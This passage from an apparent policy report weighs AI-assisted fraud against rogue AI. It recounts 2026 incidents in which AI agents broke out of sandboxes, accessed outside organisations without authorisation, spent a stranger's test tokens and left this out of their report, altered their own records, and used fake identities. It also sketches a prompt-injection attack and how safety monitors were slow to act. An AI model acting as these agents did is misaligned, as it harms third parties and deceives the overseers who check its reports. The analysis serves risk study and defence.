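| From at least March 2026 | OpenAI | Training or evaluation | Australia's Medicare statistics service | Agent read non-public files and wrote files to a server | About six months; Australia learned on 10 September |
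| From April | Anthropic | Tests of hacking skill | Three organisations | Unauthorised access; a malicious package ran on 15 systems | Up to four months |
| May | Google | Test of hacking skill | Three companies | Unauthorised access | About four months |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Coding task for a research model | Owner of a cryptocurrency test wallet | Test tokens with no cash value | OpenAI found it after three months |
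| 9–13 July | OpenAI | Test of hacking skill | Hugging Face | Internal data, credentials and code taken | Eight days after it ended |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training run | Operator of an outside chatbot | None reported | Within five days |
| Announced 15 October | Unnamed developers | Research and evaluation | Several Indian organisations | Personal and confidential records read | Unknown |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed the Medicare case at the United Nations. According to *The Tireless Threat*, a newsletter article, the case became public alongside a report by Transluce, an independent group that studies AI systems. Transluce also described attempts by OpenAI's agents to take data from a university library in New Mexico and a site called Data USA.

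In Google's case, the testers had invented a target company, but its web address happened to belong to a real one, and a mistake had left the test connected to the internet. Gemini, Google's model, guessed passwords to get into one company's system and used credentials from a public code repository to get into two others.

Anthropic's cases also involved poorly isolated tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, points out that in some of the 2026 incidents, developers had told the models that they were in a simulation even though the models had a route to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) is the source for the 15 systems in the table. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

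The wallet case did the least damage but is one of the most revealing, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese account, describes a model that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed free test tokens to finish but couldn't get any, so it wrote code to try wallet recovery phrases that people had published online. It checked 362 addresses and found a wallet with enough tokens.

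Before spending the tokens, the model considered in its reasoning whether this was ethical and concluded that the wallet looked abandoned and the tokens had no real value. Both may well be true, but the owner had not agreed to the spending. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) emphasises that the agent also left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found out on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to old records.

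The September case came after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

Several other reports are harder to assess. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports an admission by the company. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) reports an allegation covering three months, but scanning a system does not mean gaining access to it. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions agents that altered another organisation's database.

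Nobody outside the companies knows how complete this list is. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. These claims have not been tested in court, and not every incident was necessarily a successful attack.

India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, said that none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the agents, Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. The AI companies came forward themselves. Victims may not know that anything happened, so finding out about such cases depends heavily on the developers, who have detailed logs.

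For the same reason, the run of disclosures in autumn 2026 doesn't prove that agents were behaving worse than in spring. After July, developers had good reason to search their old logs, and several of the cases they announced had happened months earlier.

### The only rate available

In live tests, AISI gave agents internet access, switched off the filters against hacking, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions on live systems in 10 of 122 runs. Because AISI counted every run, the results also show how many runs had no such actions, which a list of incidents can't show.

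That is about 8% of runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%. The rate was probably higher than it would be for a product with its filters on, and Willison's complaint about such conditions applies directly. The figure also can't be compared with the 29.2% from AISI's simulated exercise, which counted completed attacks of one particular kind.

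A much lower rate could still cause trouble because developers run so many agents. If one run in a thousand led to an unauthorised action, 20,000 runs would produce about 20. The outcome in July was worse than you would expect from this calculation, because the agents' actions were not independent. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others joined in within hours.

### Do these cases count as rogue AI?

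Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike both stress the test conditions and the responsibility of the people who set them up. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the incident. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects more attacks of this kind. All three could be right, because companies that keep running capable agents in badly built tests should expect more break-ins.

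The July attack counts as rogue AI no matter how careless OpenAI was. It is more useful to debate what caused the behaviour, because a faulty set-up, an overzealous agent and an early loss of control would each require a different response.

Google's case best fits the explanation that the tests were set up badly. The testers told Gemini to attack a target, but the target's address belonged to someone else. A person given the same instructions might have made the same mistake, at least with the first company. Much of the Hugging Face incident also fits, because OpenAI set impossible tasks, gave thousands of agents a shared package store and restarted the tests after two security alerts. If faulty set-ups were the whole explanation, better sandboxes and solvable tasks would fix most of the problem.

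But a poor set-up doesn't explain why agents that recognised the limits of their task went past them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had instructions to use only one flaw in one program, but they broke out of the sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown weakness in the package store. The agent that used someone else's test wallet was not in a hacking test. In these cases the agents look overzealous. When they met an obstacle, they tried whatever might get round it, and they either treated the limits on their authority as another obstacle or found a reason why those limits didn't apply.

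OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports this. It describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and OpenAI had trained the main model to persist. The blocked spreadsheet task in May and the missing tokens in June follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, without hundreds of other agents encouraging the behavior.

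The agents' excess zeal is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. They had narrow and rather dull goals, and they collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights to pursue them. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Single-minded pursuit of a goal seems to appear at least in a model trained for persistence, although critics of the thesis doubted that current models would develop it.

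The case for an early loss of control rests mostly on what people failed to do. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company. It had wiped the agents' first message board, but they built another within two days of the tests restarting. After the attack, agents gained control of some of the systems that OpenAI used to run its tests. If California's account of September is correct, the agents were not stopped promptly even though they were detected quickly.

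However, there is little sign that the agents resisted being stopped. When a large number of runs ended on 12 July, the attack faded. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and waited for it to return. OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing, and says it had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July. This falls far short of the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

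It is debatable whether this meets the broader definition of loss of control, under which people can no longer *reliably* restrict or stop a system. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but for weeks did not realise that it needed to, which is better described as a failure of oversight. It would become a loss of control if such agents learned to hide from their operators. In July the agents practised altering their own records, though apparently only to get a better score from a scorer that did not exist.

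Overzealous agents in a faulty set-up therefore explain most of what is known. OpenAI could test how much each contributed by rerunning the same model in the same sandbox with only solvable tasks. The impossible tasks would be the main cause if the break-ins stopped, and the model would be the main cause if agents still went out of bounds whenever cheating was easier than working. Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment because they had no access to the main model, and their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

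This evidence does not show how agents behave in ordinary use. CERT-In's advisory also covered criminals who used AI agents to attack Indian companies, and Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* warns against treating such attacks and agents acting without permission as the same rogue AI problem. The warning is fair, but the victims have much the same problem in both cases, because the agents got in through exposed passwords and excessive permissions that the organisations could have fixed.

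### The known damage

None of these cases involved a reported theft of real money, an injury or a death. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, but its disclosure doesn't include the cost.

The known harm to people is to their privacy. Agents read personal data held by Indian organisations, though CERT-In has not said how many people were affected. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had posted 53 user-uploaded images on public websites. It can't notify those users because it can't match the images to their accounts. By comparison, Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of about $893 million.

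## Do the two risks overlap, and which safeguards work against both?

The two risks overlap most in hacking. A criminal who uses an AI agent to rob a company and an agent that breaks into one to get a better test score both depend on the agent's ability to find a weak point, steal passwords and keep going after a setback. The overlap with ordinary fraud is much smaller. Getting better at taking over networks doesn't make a model better at romance scams, and the scammers still need someone to launder the money. Some safeguards therefore help against both risks, while others, such as delaying a suspicious bank transfer, do very little about rogue AI.

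### The skills that both risks depend on

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10.

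The network was easier to attack than many real ones because the models started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. Even that ability matters for both risks, because each step a model can complete unaided saves a criminal some skilled labour and lets a misbehaving agent get further before anyone notices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to complete many such steps in sequence.

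AISI also measures how long a hacking task a model can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks this figure for the best models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

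Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had nearly run out of hard tasks by then, so it couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Six is also a small number of tasks to base an estimate on, but other measurements are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks in general, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

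Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that all 23 of the two models' completed runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, were successful. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. However, AISI did not measure how much these models could help a human attacker, which would be the most useful thing to know about criminal use.

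Real attacks seem to be increasing too. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from organisations looking harder. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but the NCSC said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be persistent.

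### Cases between the two categories

Prompt injection lets a criminal use an honest person's agent. An agent that summarises email receives both its user's request and the emails as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from text it is only supposed to read. A criminal can therefore send an email with an instruction to forward the user's other messages. Rescorla (2026) gives this example in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* and concludes that an agent's behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever it reads anything from a third party.

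Many of the usual defences against misuse don't help when a criminal tricks someone else's agent, because the user is innocent and the criminal may not have an account with the AI company. The developer has to make the agent harder to trick, and whoever runs it has to limit what it can do, just as they would with an agent that might go wrong by itself.

The documented case closest to a criminal losing track of an agent involves a free hacking tool called ARTEX. Its author released it in July 2026 and said it was only for authorised security tests. A person sets the goal, and several AI agents plan and carry out the work using whatever model the person connects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI warned in November that attackers had been using it since August and that some had gained privileged access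 to a target in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people.

In October and early November, decoy systems that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded agents, probably ARTEX's, searching for keys to commercial AI models. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) adds that stolen keys paid for further searches. An agent that covers its own costs could, in principle, keep running after its owner had lost interest or gone to prison. Amazon's records don't show that this happened. Somebody may have been supervising the agents throughout, and Amazon could not verify the agents' reported successes elsewhere. But a runaway agent like this would be harder to deal with than one at OpenAI, because the person best placed to stop it would have a strong reason not to report it.

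An honest user can also end up with an agent that deceives people, as GPT-6 Astra did when it used fake identities in AISI's simulation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents in live tests as having taken "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. This was rogue AI rather than crime, but a programmer who gets a message from an invented colleague has much the same problem whether a criminal or an overzealous agent sent it. Checking the sender's identity through another channel would help in either case.

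Politicians sometimes treat the two risks as one. After a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, and he cited it to argue that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The government had not publicly identified the attackers or their tools. If a gang was directing a model that followed its instructions, humans were already in control, and keeping them in control would not have prevented the attack.

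### Safeguards that AI developers control

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, while filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to get round its hacking restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a criminal can try again. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and each one gives the company another chance to notice.

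Rescorla calls such guardrails "modestly effective". They work best when a harmful request looks harmful, as a request to attack a server often does. Refusals can do little about the office work of a scam compound, such as translating a friendly message, because those requests look harmless. Filters against hacking can also stop a rogue agent, because they respond to what the model is doing regardless of who wanted it done, but OpenAI had switched them off for the July test.

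Account monitoring can catch some of what refusals miss, because it looks for patterns across messages. One translated message about a fee looks innocent, but several hundred sent to different people look suspicious. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so the model refuses a wider range of their requests. Identity checks make a ban harder to evade, though criminals using stolen accounts can pass as the real owners for a while. Both measures also affect honest customers. Monitoring reduces their privacy because the company has to examine their conversations too, and identity checks may exclude people without accepted documents.

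Developers can watch their own agents in much the same way. OpenAI's listed safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring agents' complete runs, including their written reasoning. This helps only if an alarm leads to action. OpenAI's staff dismissed one alarm in June and, if California is right, were slow to act on another in September. An automatic stop would be faster but would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

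With staged access, a developer gives a powerful model first to selected users, such as companies that protect important systems, and to everyone else later or in a restricted form. This gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. Organizations that aren't selected, perhaps a small hospital, have to wait. Staged access would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI itself was running the agents. OpenAI has also introduced a closer equivalent for rogue AI, an alignment test that a model must pass before the developer's own staff can use it.

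Alignment training targets rogue behaviour directly by rewarding a model for staying within its instructions and reporting honestly. GPT-6 Astra's mixed test results suggest that this training works better on failures a developer has thought of than in new situations. The training's effect on crime depends on whether the model puts the law and the developer's rules above its user's wishes. It can also make an agent less useful to honest users, if the agent becomes so cautious that it keeps stopping to ask permission.

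Isolation and narrow permissions don't depend on the model behaving well. Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. An agent that books meetings has to see when people are free and send invitations, but it doesn't need to read their email or make payments. If it has only the permissions it needs, it can make a mess of the calendar or reveal when someone is away, but it can't empty a bank account. This limit holds whether the agent makes a mistake, pursues its task too aggressively or follows a criminal's hidden instruction.

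The weak point of this approach is that the sandbox itself can have a flaw, which the agents found in the July break-in. Tight limits also make agents less useful, so a company that bought an agent to save labour will be tempted to loosen them. Limits on agents also don't stop a scammer who only wants a chatbot to write letters.

### Safeguards that work from outside

Potential victims can limit damage on their own systems. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC advises organisations to cut unnecessary exposure to the internet, protect administrator accounts and repair known weaknesses within hours rather than days. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The NCSC's advice works against a criminal, a criminal's AI and an AI agent that strays outside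 its test. Following it isn't cheap, and an organisation that installs every update within hours will occasionally install a faulty one.

Incident reporting lets one victim's discovery protect others. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed who was behind the July attack by comparing stolen credentials. In its ARTEX alert, the FBI asked organisations for technical traces of attacks. Britain plans to make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. But fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Reporting takes staff time during an emergency, can expose a company to lawsuits, and can't prevent the first incident.

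A payment delay gives a victim time to think, and the bank doesn't have to know whether AI was involved. But banks can't hold every transfer. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 transfers are fraudulent, and a bank's system holds 90% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the honest ones. It then stops 90 frauds and delays 999 honest payments, about eleven for each fraud. (These figures are invented.)

Payment delays should work best when the victim is likely to discover the truth quickly. An accounts clerk fooled by a call from a fake chief executive may meet the real one the next morning, but a man who has been writing to a supposed girlfriend for two months may confirm the payment anyway. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually impossible to reverse, but a bank can still hold the victim's payment for the cryptocurrency. A delay also gives people a chance to cancel a payment that their own AI agent made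 by mistake, though it doesn't stop an agent from stealing data.

American phone companies already use caller authentication, which means they digitally sign calls to vouch that the caller may use the number on the screen. This makes a bank's number harder to imitate, but it doesn't check the voice, and a fraudster can still call from his own number. It also doesn't cover messaging apps such as Telegram, where scammers do much of their work. A company can get more protection by requiring staff to call back on a number they already have. Even perfect authentication would have a limited effect on total AI-related losses, since cloned-voice "distress" calls account for less than 1% of those reported to the FBI.

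The ratings in the table are rough judgements because there is little direct evidence of how much most of these measures reduce losses or break-ins.

| Safeguard | Effect on criminal use | Effect on rogue AI | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Moderate for hacking, small for ordinary fraud | Moderate for hacking, if switched on | Block some defenders |
| Account monitoring and identity checks | Moderate | Moderate, if the developer also monitors its own agents and acts on alarms | Loss of privacy; stolen accounts |
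| Staged access | Moderate but temporary | Small, since developers run models before release | Some defenders have to wait |
| Alignment training | Uncertain | Possibly large, but unreliable in new situations | Over-cautious agents; good test scores can mislead |
| Isolation and narrow permissions | Large for hijacked agents, none for scam messages | Large, if the isolation holds | Less useful agents |
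| Incident reporting | Moderate | Moderate | Comes after the first harm; legal exposure |
| Payment delays | Possibly large for bank transfers | Small | Hold up honest payments |
| Caller authentication | Small | Very small | Doesn't cover messaging apps |

### How far open-weight models weaken the defences

Developers lose most of their safeguards when they publish a model's parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards remaining on recent open-weight models hardly impeded its hacking tests.

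AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as an open one and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the simulated networks. It was therefore 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models that AISI tested through most of 2025.

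Results for a newer open model, Kimi K3, are similar. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it jointly with AISI and placed it well below the most recent closed models on hacking. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the 32-step network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released about five months before Kimi K3, averaged 16, so the gap between open and closed models is again about five months.

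Open models can trail the best models by fewer months without catching up in ability. In 2025 they were about eight months behind, and the length of task that the best models could handle was doubling every eight months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. With a gap of 5.5 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, they could handle tasks about 44% as long. This crude calculation suggests that the relative gap has barely changed. But defenders now have less time to prepare. The NCSC, which puts the gap at 4 to 6 months, expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI is more cautious and says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

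This gap limits how much closed models' safeguards can do against hackers. Even if every closed model refused to help criminals, they could still use an open model a few months behind, and some already seem to prefer open models. The FBI found that ARTEX attackers mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable, cheap and had no obvious guardrails when the user described the work as a security test. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, though V4-Pro got less far.

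The gap between open models and the best models hardly matters for ordinary fraud. AI-written phishing emails already matched those of human experts in 2024, so any open model that writes as well as the models of that time is good enough. Holding back the best models therefore delays scammers very little, although it does delay hackers.

Open-weight models affect rogue AI differently. Whoever runs a copy can still switch it off, but many of those people will have worse sandboxes than OpenAI's. No single company will hold the kind of logs that revealed most of the 2026 break-ins, so a similar break-in by an agent running on a private copy might go undetected.

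None of this justifies banning open models. Organisations can run them without sending private data to an AI company, and nobody can change or withdraw the copy they use. Some safety research also requires access to a model's parameters. Rescorla wants trusted providers to offer both open and closed models, so that people don't have to depend on suppliers they have reason to distrust.

### When safeguards conflict

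A filter that blocks hacking questions also blocks some people trying to stop hackers. Someone who asks how a piece of malicious code works may have written it or found it on a hospital's server. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem in July and had to use an open-weight model instead. Strict filters on closed models can therefore leave defenders with nothing better than the open models attackers can also use.

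Verified access for defenders is an obvious remedy, but it has to be in place before an attack, because a company that has just found an intruder can't wait for somebody to check its documents. Verification also favours large organisations with security departments, and a defender's stolen account would be especially valuable to a criminal.

Testing creates a similar conflict. Switching safeguards off helps testers judge both risks, since it shows how much help a criminal could get from the model and how the model behaves without them. But the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's own incident both happened in tests of this kind, and the people these tests put at risk had not agreed to take part.

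AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October 2026, it was ready to resume most of its work. It ran the Zero Energy tests without an internet connection, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic.

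## How can present losses be weighed against a possible catastrophe?

The simplest way to compare a loss that happens every year with a catastrophe that may never happen is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability, which gives the expected harm. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year has an expected cost of $1 billion, the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

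### The break-even probability

Nobody knows the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, but one can work out how high it would have to be to match the losses from fraud. Americans reported losing $893 million in AI-related complaints in 2025. Suppose that they lose the same amount every year, that AI caused all of it, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The two expected harms are then equal when

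*yearly probability* = $893 million ÷ $10 trillion ≈ 0.009%

or about 1 in 11,000. On these assumptions, anyone who puts the yearly chance of catastrophe above that should consider it the larger harm, and anyone who puts it lower should worry more about fraud.

The $10 trillion figure is only a round number and is far too low for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, it would come to $12,500 per death. The last column of the table uses $1 million per death instead, which makes the total $800 trillion.

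| Yearly fraud losses | What the figure covers | Break-even probability, $10 trillion catastrophe | Break-even probability, $800 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $149 million | Harm added by AI, if AI raises criminals' takings by a fifth | 0.0015% | 0.00002% |
| $893 million | American complaints that mention AI | 0.009% | 0.0001% |
| $20.9 billion | All losses reported to the FBI | 0.21% | 0.003% |
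| $442 billion | Consumer losses to scams of every kind in 42 countries | 4.4% | 0.06% |

The choice of fraud estimate alone changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000. None of the rows gives a quite fair comparison. The last two include a great deal of fraud committed without AI. The first three make fraud look too small because they cover only complaints to the FBI, most of them American, whereas a catastrophe would affect everyone. Stolen money also still exists in the criminal's hands, while a catastrophe would destroy what it took. But the totals leave out the harm fraud does to victims beyond the money they lose.

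### What an extra dollar prevents

Even a reliable answer wouldn't tell a government how to spend its budget. No government can buy the end of fraud or the end of catastrophic risk. It can buy measures that reduce one or the other slightly, so it should compare what the next dollar would prevent:

- For fraud, *harm averted per dollar* = *r* × *L* ÷ *C*
- For catastrophe, *harm averted per dollar* = *d* × *D* ÷ *C*

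*C* is the yearly cost of the measure. *L* is yearly fraud losses, and *r* is the share of them that the measure prevents. *D* is the size of the catastrophe, and *d* is how much the measure lowers the catastrophe's yearly probability.

Suppose two hypothetical measures each cost $10 million a year. A system for delaying suspicious payments prevents 0.1% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI, which is $20.9 million, or $2.09 per dollar spent. A research programme on controlling AI agents lowers the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by two in a million, which prevents an expected loss of $20 million, or $2 per dollar spent. The returns are almost equal, and neither calculation uses the total probability of catastrophe. People who put that probability at 1% a year and people who put it at 0.01% could therefore agree about the research programme, if they agree about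 how much it would lower the probability.

*L* includes all fraud losses here because a payment delay works whether or not the criminal used AI. If *L* included only AI-related losses, the same system would appear to return 9 cents per dollar. For measures that act on the AI itself, such as refusals, *L* should include only the harm added by AI.

A problem is neglected if it receives little money or work for its size. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually choose the cheapest and most promising measures. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million research field by 10%, but a $1 billion field by only 0.1%. If a 1% increase in effort solved the same share of either problem, the problem with the larger budget would have to be 100 times as harmful for the extra $1 million to do as much good there.

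Tractability is how much a problem shrinks as people put more effort into it. A field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do, in which case extra money will achieve little even if the problem looks neglected.

Irreversibility affects both the size of a harm and when people need to work on preventing it. A bank that sets the wrong payment delays for stopping fraud can adjust the delays after seeing the next year's losses. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people would have no chance to apply what they learned, so they have to work on prevention before they have proof that it is needed. Fraud can also be irreversible for a pensioner who loses her savings, but society can still learn from her case.

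MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides some evidence on how much these risks could be reduced. It reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks, including fraud, for the years 2025 to 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments added no new measures specific to AI, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Assuming practical, cost-effective efforts, they put only five above 10%. Those five included dangerous capabilities, as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but not fraud.

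Every risk stayed above 5%, so the average for fraud with these measures must be between 5 and 10%. The experts therefore thought that a reasonable effort would leave fraud less likely to turn catastrophic than weapons and cyberattacks. This doesn't show that a dollar spent fighting fraud achieves more, because that would depend on how likely a catastrophe was before the measures and how much they cost.

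### What experts estimate

A chance of more than 5% that fraud becomes a catastrophe within five years is less surprising given MIT's definition of catastrophic harm, which could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Estimated worldwide losses from scams of every kind are already well above $100 billion. Extinction is a much stricter threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. An argument for extinction must therefore include a further mechanism that reaches the survivors.

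Much of the difference between published estimates comes from what people were estimating. The table compares four groups.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
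| Experts on AI risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Similar to the researchers' question, but assuming "unimpeded" development | Not comparable | Median between 40 and 60%, mean 50.5% |

The figures for AI researchers come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents received this version of the question. The latest results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses.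 About half of the researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and about a quarter gave them at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

The Harvard figures show how much survey results depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between these figures and the researchers' answers largely to the audience having chosen to attend, and also to differences in wording and timing.

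Individual experts disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for permanent disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists at 46%, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

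The most useful forecasts for this comparison come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because the same panel considered both catastrophe and crime. If AI is still a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by then at 0.08%. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the estimate is 1%. Spread evenly over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, these come to about 0.02% and 0.2% a year. Even the lower annual figure is about twice the first break-even probability, 0.009%. The break-even probability for all losses reported to the FBI is about ten times the lower figure and roughly equal to the higher one.

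The panel also expects reported cybercrime losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Rapid progress would therefore add $24 billion a year in reported losses. It would also raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%, or by about 0.16 percentage points a year. These two increases are equally bad if the catastrophe is counted as a loss of about $15 trillion. That is roughly $18,000 for each person killed, assuming the minimum of 800 million deaths, and most people would value those lives far more highly.

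The calculation is rough because it subtracts one median from another and compares American losses with worldwide deaths. But if each life is valued at $1 million, the estimate of the added chance of catastrophe would have to be more than 50 times too high for the added crime to be the larger harm.

### Are these numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can sometimes calculate the chance of a failure from physics. A catastrophe caused by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. No one can check whether a forecaster is good at judging such events, because they haven't happened. A forecaster with an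 excellent record on elections might be wrong by a factor of 100 about the chance of extinction, and an error of that size would make the break-even calculation useless.

The AI Impacts results give this objection some support. The researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 as the date when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Different definitions may explain part of this 56-year gap, but people who give such different answers to similar questions probably don't have precise probabilities in mind.

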